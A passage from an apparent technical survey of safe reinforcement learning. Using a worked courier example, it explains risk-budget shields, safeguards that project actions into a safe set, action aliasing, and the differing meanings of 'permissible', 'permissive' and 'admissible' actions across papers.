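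No policy within the limit earns a higher return. Action c earns 3 for a risk of 0.6, or 5 per unit of risk, while d earns 2.5 per unit. With a total risk of 0.3, the courier can collect at most 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in s1 and at most 2 in s0. For any limit λ up to 0.36, the best return is 2 + 5λ. The factor of 5 is also the penalty at which the courier switches from c to e.

| Requirement | Best policy | Return | Risk |
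|---|---|---|---|
| none | (a, c) | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| risk at most 0.3 | a, then c with probability 5/6 and e with 1/6 | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| risk at most 0.3, deterministic | (a, d) | 2.6 | 0.24 |
| zero risk | (a, e) | 2.0 | 0 |

Restricting the courier to deterministic policies costs three times as much return as the risk limit itself, 0.9 compared with 0.3.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six environments, with risk limits between 0.001 and 0.05. The largest, a version of the game Pacman, had more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent kept to its limit throughout training in all six. In the four grid worlds where reaching a target earned a reward of 1, its average return reached 1 or almost 1, so the limit reduced the final return very little. It did make training slower. In two of these grid worlds, lava makes the direct route to the target too risky. An unshielded agent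 immediately learned to go straight ahead, while the shielded agent needed much longer to find the safer route. CPO and a method that adjusts its penalties during training respected the limits but earned significantly less than the shielded agent in every environment.

The shield requires knowledge of the transition probabilities that affect safety. The budget also enlarges the state and action sets, which can slow learning.

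*ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) does not need a known model. Its budget limits the expected total cost, which can represent risk, and the agent learns from experience to estimate the lowest cost achievable after each action. When the agent proposes a mixture of actions that would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to meet the budget. If the courier has a budget of 0.5 and proposes to take c with certainty, at an expected cost of 0.6, the shield substitutes e with probability (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6 = 1/6. This produces the same mixture as before.

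The guarantee allows for errors in the estimates. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the expected cost exceeds the starting budget by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ_c), where γ_c is the discount factor for costs. With γ_c = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows an excess of up to 2, so a tight guarantee requires accurate estimates.

The proof that this method keeps the best safe return covers only deterministic environments. In other environments, the method can waste some of the budget, because it gives every possible next state that state's minimum cost plus the same surplus. Without discounting, the courier would have a budget of 0.3 after a, whether it reached s1 or the goal, and at the goal the budget is useless. In s1 it could take c only half of the time, for a return of 2.9 instead of 3.5. In experiments with simulated robots, only one of five other methods kept costs about as low during training,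 and its return was lower.

*SC2*, by Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, again assumes a known model and extends the budget to nested requirements, such as "with probability at least 0.9, stay in states where the probability of avoiding bad states forever is at least 0.6". A designer might want a person to take over in states where that probability is lower. The agent keeps a separate number for each part of the requirement. The paper proves that this shield, too, is safe during training and preserves the best return among the policies that meet the requirement.

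### Learning when a safeguard overrides the agent

A shield can allow the best safe policy and still make it hard for the agent to find. One difficulty is deciding whether to credit the reward to the proposed action or to the executed one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares these options for continuous actions, such as a steering angle, when a safeguard replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one.

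Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the safeguard is part of the environment or part of the policy. They assume that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so that every proposed action has a single nearest safe action. If the safeguard is part of the environment, the agent learns the value of the actions it proposes and does not observe their replacements. If it is part of the policy, the agent learns the values of executed actions only, and the algorithm updates the policy by computing how a small change in the proposed action would have changed the executed one.

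The two arrangements can still learn differently because the safeguard maps many unsafe actions to the same safe action, so all of them earn the same return. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. It also happens at the courier's crossing, where a perfect filter turns c, d and e into e, but it does little harm there because the agent has only three actions to compare. An agent with continuous actions usually improves by following the slope of its value estimates, which aliasing removes.

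Suppose a car may steer between −1 and 1, angles above 0.3 are unsafe, and the best angle is 0.1. The safeguard executes

Φ(u) = min(u, 0.3).

The safeguard reduces steering proposals of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 to 0.3. A small change to any of these proposals doesn't change the steering, so the agent gets no indication that it should steer less. When actions have several dimensions, the agent loses information only about changes in the direction in which the safeguard moves its action.

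When the safeguard is part of the policy, the gradient is exactly zero wherever the safeguard intervenes, because the derivative of Φ is 0 there. When the safeguard is part of the environment, the agent gets its gradient from a learned value estimate. A perfect estimate would also be flat where the safeguard intervenes, but an imperfect one may still slope in a useful direction. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expected aliasing to do more harm when the safeguard is part of the policy.

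The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action, such as w(u − Φ(u))². With w = 1, the penalty is 0.36 for a proposal of 0.9 but only 0.01 for one of 0.4, which encourages the agent to move towards the safe range. Designers subtract the penalty from the reward when the safeguard is part of the environment, and can add it directly to the policy's training loss when the safeguard is part of the policy. Adding it to the loss ignores later consequences and brings the agent only to the edge of the safe range, 0.3 in the example. Markgraf and colleagues propose training a second value estimate to predict all future penalties, which can also lead the agent further inside the range.

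They tested these options on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's battery and heat pump. The next table shows returns averaged over seven training runs of TD3, an algorithm that learns deterministic policies. Returns closer to zero are better. The columns with penalties show the best result among four values of w, and the last column also takes the better of the two kinds of penalty.

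| Task | Safeguard in environment | Same, with penalty | Safeguard in policy | Same, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without penalties, putting the safeguard in the policy gave clearly worse results on three of the four tasks, as expected, partly because some training runs never settled. With penalties, it did about as well as the alternative or better on every task. The comparison somewhat favours the results with penalties, since each is the best of several attempts. Training with the safeguard in the policy also took about 3.5 to 12.5 times as long, because the algorithm must compute how the safeguard responds to each proposed action.

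Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for methods such as A2C, which choose actions at random and learn only the values of states. A2C also had the most extreme failure, on the pendulum task. Without a penalty, its average return was −177 and the safeguard intervened about 170 times per episode. The agent was safe but had learned almost nothing. When the policy's training included a penalty on the distance, the return rose to about −7.5.

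In principle, such penalties do not lower the best achievable return, because an agent can always avoid them by proposing the action that the safeguard would have executed. But agents explore by varying their actions at random, and near the edge of the safe range these variations incur penalties. This may explain why large penalty weights sometimes lowered the return. In the building task, a weight of 1 with the safeguard in the environment ended all interventions, but the average return fell from −16.1 to −23.1. In the navigation task, where the best safe route runs close to the obstacles, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1, and interventions rose from about 84 to 97 per episode.

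## Why are these definitions confused, and how can a reader tell them apart?

In their review of earlier work, Politowicz and colleagues say that Junges and colleagues use "permissibility" for a different concept, "referring to non-exclusivity in sets instead of safety and optimality". This is only partly right, because Junges and colleagues' definition does include safety. The rest of the description is accurate. The definition applies to a set of choices that don't exclude one another, not to a single action, and it leaves out costs, so optimality has no part in it.

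Junges and colleagues call a permissive policy a "permissive scheduler", and it may allow any choices, even dangerous ones. But the agent explores only within safe permissive schedulers, whose compliant policies all stay within the risk limit, a requirement that the remark leaves out.

The remark also replaces "permissive" with "permissible". Junges and colleagues write of "permissive" schedulers and their "permissiveness", which describe a rule that gives permission, while "permissible" describes an action that receives it. Politowicz and colleagues also count this work among methods that use a set of safe states. Junges and colleagues name bad states, but a risk limit such as 0.3 doesn't divide the other states into safe and unsafe ones.

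### Overlapping vocabulary

Even "permissible action" has two meanings in this literature. In the proof that their learning rule converges, Goodall and Belardinelli describe safe policies as "those restricted to only permissible actions", where an action is permissible if the lowest risk achievable after it is below the limit for that step. At the crossing s1, a limit of 0.3 permits only e, whereas the definition based on optimality permits only c once the courier knows all the values.

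*Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) uses "admissible" for any action available in a state, although the word looks like another synonym. An admissible action in this sense can be both dangerous and suboptimal. Other common words also change meaning from one work to the next.

| Expression | Where | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| permissible action | Politowicz and colleagues | not known to be incapable of leading to the best return |
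| permissible action | Goodall and Belardinelli | followed by a low enough achievable risk |
| permissive scheduler | Junges and colleagues | a rule that leaves a set of choices open in each state |
| admissible action | Feinstein and colleagues | available in the state |
| allowed action | Milani Fard and Pineau, in defining the model | available in the state |
| allowed action | Dräger and colleagues | included in the permissive policy |
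| enabled action | Dräger and colleagues | available in the state |
| enabled event | Ramadge and Wonham | permitted by the supervisor |

Papers also use the same symbol with different meanings. For Goodall and Belardinelli, ε = 0.05 means the agent may violate the safety specification with a probability of up to 5%. For Milani Fard and Pineau, it means the agent must earn at least 95% of the best return. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses ε for the absolute amount by which the return may fall short of the best. The courier's best return is 3.8, so ε = 0.05 requires a return of at least 3.61 in Milani Fard and Pineau's sense and 3.75 in Grand-Clément's.

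"Set-valued" is ambiguous too. The set-valued policies of Tang and colleagues give a set of actions for each state, while Feinstein and colleagues study a set-valued equation whose sets contain achievable costs. Milani Fard and Pineau call a policy that offers several actions "non-deterministic". The word may suggest random choice, but they call a policy that chooses at random "probabilistic".

### Enlarging the set or shrinking it

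The definitions also have opposite aims. Dräger and colleagues want permissive policies to "allow as many actions as possible", because an action may become unavailable while the system is running, or a new requirement may make another action preferable. Politowicz and colleagues treat permissibility as part of action elimination, which aims to remove actions.

For the courier with a risk limit of 0.3, permissive synthesis can start with one action in each state and add others until it allows four of the five. Action elimination starts with all five and, given enough knowledge, ends with two. A larger set is a better result for permissive synthesis, but for action elimination it means the agent has more to learn.

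The definitions also differ in which mistake is worse. If action elimination keeps a bad action, the agent wastes time on it but can still find the best policy, whereas removing a good action may make the best return unreachable. In permissive synthesis, allowing one action too many can break the safety guarantee, whereas excluding a safe action only reduces the agent's freedom and perhaps its return. A designer who is unsure about an action should therefore keep it in action elimination and leave it out in permissive synthesis.

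### When a list of allowed actions is enough

Only some requirements on policies can be expressed exactly as a list of allowed actions for each state. A reader can identify them with a short test.

Let C be a non-empty set of deterministic policies, such as all those with a risk of at most 0.3. A combination of policies in C takes, in each state, an action that some policy in C takes there. It may follow a different member of C in each state. The test is as follows:

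A list of allowed actions per state describes C exactly if and only if every combination of policies in C is also in C.

To prove this, first suppose that such a list exists. Every policy in C takes only listed actions, so every combination does too and therefore belongs to C. Now suppose that C contains all its combinations. For each state s, list the actions that policies in C take there:

θ(s) = {π(s) : π ∈ C}.

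Every policy in C complies with this list. Conversely, a policy that complies with the list takes, in each state, an action that some policy in C takes there. It is therefore a combination of policies in C, so it belongs to C.

In a small model, a reader can count policies to check whether a list of allowed actions for each state describes C exactly. If the policies in C use n(s) different actions in state s, the number of combinations is the product of all the n(s). Such a list exists if and only if C contains that many policies. For the courier with a risk limit of 0.3, C has five policies, which use two actions in s0 and three in s1. There are 2 × 3 = 6 combinations, so no list describes C exactly. The combination missing from C is the unsafe policy (a, c).

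Mathematicians call a set with this property a Cartesian product. Grand-Clément studies the same kind of independence between states in sets of possible transition probabilities, where the usual term is "rectangular".

### Which requirements pass

The requirement of zero risk from every state in the maximal safe set Ω* passes the test. A policy meets this requirement exactly when it takes a safe action in each of those states, and its action in one state doesn't affect which actions are safe in another.

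The best discounted return from every state also passes. By the fundamental theorem of MDPs, a memoryless policy achieves it exactly when it uses only actions with the highest Q*. The proof by Grand-Clément shows why a policy can combine such actions freely. If a policy π uses only these actions, the optimal values satisfy the one-step equation for π:

V*(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V*(s′).

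When γ is below 1, the value of π is the only solution to this equation, so V^π = V* however the policy combines these actions.

A risk limit above zero can fail, as the courier example shows, and applying the limit from every state doesn't necessarily help. In the earlier example with two crossings, the limit is 0.3, and hurrying at either crossing causes an accident with probability 0.3. Three of the four policies stay within the limit from both crossings, but the one that hurries at both does not.

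ε-optimality can fail for a similar reason, because small losses add up. In the earlier example with actions x, x′, y and y′, three of the four policies earn at least 95% of the best return. Choosing both x′ and y′ earns only 94%.

If a requirement fails the test, the designer can use a stricter one that passes. Milani Fard and Pineau's conservative policy does this for ε-optimality by testing each action as if later choices will use up the whole tolerance. Tang and colleagues prove that this leaves at least one action in every state if no reward is negative. With ε for the tolerance, the left-hand side of the test for the best action a* equals

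ε R(s, a*) + (1 − ε) V*(s),

which is at least (1 − ε)V*(s) when the reward is not negative.

When rewards are negative, even the best action can fail the conservative policy's test. Suppose the only action in a state has a reward of −1 and leads to a state worth 11, without discounting. V* is then 10, so with ε = 0.05 the action must score at least 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. It scores −1 + 0.95 × 11 = 9.45, so the conservative policy has no action in that state, even though the optimal value is positive.

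Permission can also depend on more than the current state. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) gives an example in which the agent may move right from a grid cell if it arrived by one route, but not if it arrived by another. The agent can still try all four actions in that cell at some point during learning. In a second example, a supervisor prevents the agent from ever taking a certain action in the lower two rows of a grid, so the agent never learns what that action does there. The paper identifies exactly when such restrictions preserve optimality for a class of problems with known, deterministic environments.

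### How the starting state changes the answer

The two requirements that pass do so because they apply from every state, and both can fail if they apply only from the initial state. Suppose the courier has another action f in s0 that leads straight to the goal and earns 3.8. If the courier takes f, it never reaches s1, so the action it plans to take there affects neither its return nor its risk.

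The policies (a, c) and (f, e) now both achieve the best return from s0. Combining a from the first with e from the second gives (a, e), which returns only 2. Similarly, (f, c) and (a, e) both have zero risk from s0, but combining a from the second with c from the first gives (a, c), which has a risk of 0.36.

Grand-Clément distinguishes an optimal policy, which is best for a given distribution of starting states, from a uniformly optimal one, which is best for every starting state. Only uniform optimality can be expressed as a list of allowed actions, because a memoryless, uniformly optimal policy has no poor actions in any state, whereas an optimal policy can have them in states it never visits.

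### Why discounting matters

Undiscounted optimality can fail the test even if it applies from every state. Suppose there are two states, u and v. In each, the agent can exit, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or move to the other state, which gives a reward of 0. With γ = 1, the four deterministic policies have the following returns.

| Action in u | Action in v | Return from u | Return from v |
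|---|---|---|---|
| exit | exit | 1 | 1 |
| pass | exit | 1 | 1 |
| exit | pass | 1 | 1 |
| pass | pass | 0 | 0 |

Passing in one state is harmless if the agent exits from the other, but an agent that passes in both states moves back and forth forever and earns nothing. Three of the four combinations of actions are therefore optimal. No list of allowed actions for each state describes exactly those three, because a list that allows all of them also allows the agent to pass in both states.

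Comparing Q* with V* doesn't reveal the problem. The best return from either state is 1, so

Q*(u, pass) = 0 + V*(v) = 1 = V*(u),

and the same holds in v. Passing is therefore permissible in both states under the definition based on optimality. It can lead to the best return, but an agent that takes only permissible actions may still earn nothing.

The proof for discounted returns fails without discounting because the one-step equation no longer has a unique solution. For the policy that always passes, the equation requires only that u and v have equal values, so both the optimal values of 1 and the policy's actual values of 0 satisfy it. With γ = 0.99, passing is worth at most 0.99, so exiting is the only optimal action in each state.

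A deadline also solves the problem if the state records how many steps remain. Passing when only one step remains then earns nothing, so the test excludes it. The courier example doesn't need discounting because every episode ends after at most two actions.

### What each definition allows the courier to do

The next table compares the definitions on the original courier example, without f. "Best return" is the highest expected return of any policy that makes only allowed choices, and "worst risk" is the highest risk of any such policy.

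| Definition | Allowed in s0 | Allowed in s1 | Best return | Worst risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality, nothing known yet | a, b | c, d, e | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| Optimality, everything known | a | c | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| ε-optimality, ε = 0.05 | a | c | 3.8 | 0.36 |
| Recursive safety | a, b | e | 2.0 | 0 |
| Risk test on each action, limit 0.3 | a, b | e | 2.0 | 0 |
| Safe permissive policy, λ = 0.3 (one option) | a, b | d, e | 2.6 | 0.24 |
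| Safe permissive policy, λ = 0.3 (another option) | b | c, d, e | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Risk budget of 0.3 | a, b | any mixture within the remaining budget | 3.5 | 0.30 |
| Safe and permissible, everything known | a | none | undefined | undefined |
| Best of the safe actions | a | e | 2.0 | 0 |

No single action in s1 is allowed in every row. The first two rows have the same best return and worst risk, although one allows five actions and the other allows two. Eliminating suboptimal actions leaves the worst risk unchanged here because the policy with the best return is also the riskiest. If the riskiest actions were suboptimal, eliminating them would reduce the worst risk.

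The risk test on each action and the safe permissive policies use the same limit of 0.3, but only the permissive policies can include d. The action test applies the limit in s1, where d fails with probability 0.4. For the permissive policies, the limit applies from s0, where the courier has at most a 0.6 probability of reaching s1, so the risk from d is at most 0.24.

The action test is stricter in this example because the courier takes only one risky action. It is more lenient in the example with two crossings because it lets the robot hurry at both and reach a risk of 0.51. A reader therefore can't tell which definition is safer from the numerical limit alone.

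### Five questions to ask of a text

1. Does the text judge one action or a set? A definition of a set usually contains a phrase such as "every compliant policy". Dräger and colleagues, for example, call a permissive policy sound if any strategy that complies with it meets the requirement. If permission belongs to the set, an action may lose it when the designer adds another action elsewhere, as the courier's action c does when the designer adds a.

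2. Does the standard concern safety or return? One way to find out is to change the rewards and leave everything else the same. If the set of permitted actions could change, the definition depends on return. The sets of safe actions in Goodall and Belardinelli's work would stay the same, because they depend only on the probability of reaching a bad state. Under the definition based on optimality, a larger penalty for failure can reverse the verdict on c and e. Politowicz and colleagues' combined definition uses both standards, so a blocked action may be unsafe, suboptimal or both.

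3. If the text calls a policy optimal, which policies does it compare? For the courier, the best return ranges from 3.8 among all policies to 2 among those with no risk. Junges and colleagues call a policy "locally optimal" if it is the cheapest within the current permissive scheduler, and "globally optimal" if no safe policy is cheaper. Goodall and Belardinelli's learning rule finds the best return within the action restrictions, which may be less than the best return within the overall risk limit.

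4. Does permission require evidence, or only the absence of evidence against the action? Under the definition based on optimality, an action that nobody has examined is permissible. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield does the opposite when it works with an estimated model. If the limit is ε_t and the estimated risk may be wrong by ε′, the shield allows an action only when

   estimated risk ≤ ε_t − ε′.

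For example, if the limit is 0.05 and the estimate could be off by 0.02, the shield allows an action only when the estimate is at most 0.03. Greater uncertainty therefore makes this shield block more actions, whereas action elimination keeps more actions when uncertainty is greater.

5. From which states does the standard apply? Definitions can differ on this even within one paper. Milani Fard and Pineau define an optimal policy by its value in the initial state, but require an ε-optimal policy to perform well from every state. Junges and colleagues apply the risk limit only from the initial state.

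Under a risk limit, the best policy can depend on the starting state. With a limit of 0.3, the best policy from s0 takes c with probability 5/6 if the courier reaches s1. A courier that starts in s1 may take c with probability at most 0.3/0.6 = 1/2.

The same problem arises when a decision maker has several kinds of cost. Feinstein and colleagues show that if we choose an achievable combination of costs separately for each starting state, no single Markov policy (one whose choices depend only on the current state and time) may achieve them all. Suppose two starting states both lead to a third, where one action costs money and the other takes time. A planner may prefer to spend money after one start and time after the other, but a Markov policy must make the same choice in the third state regardless of the start.
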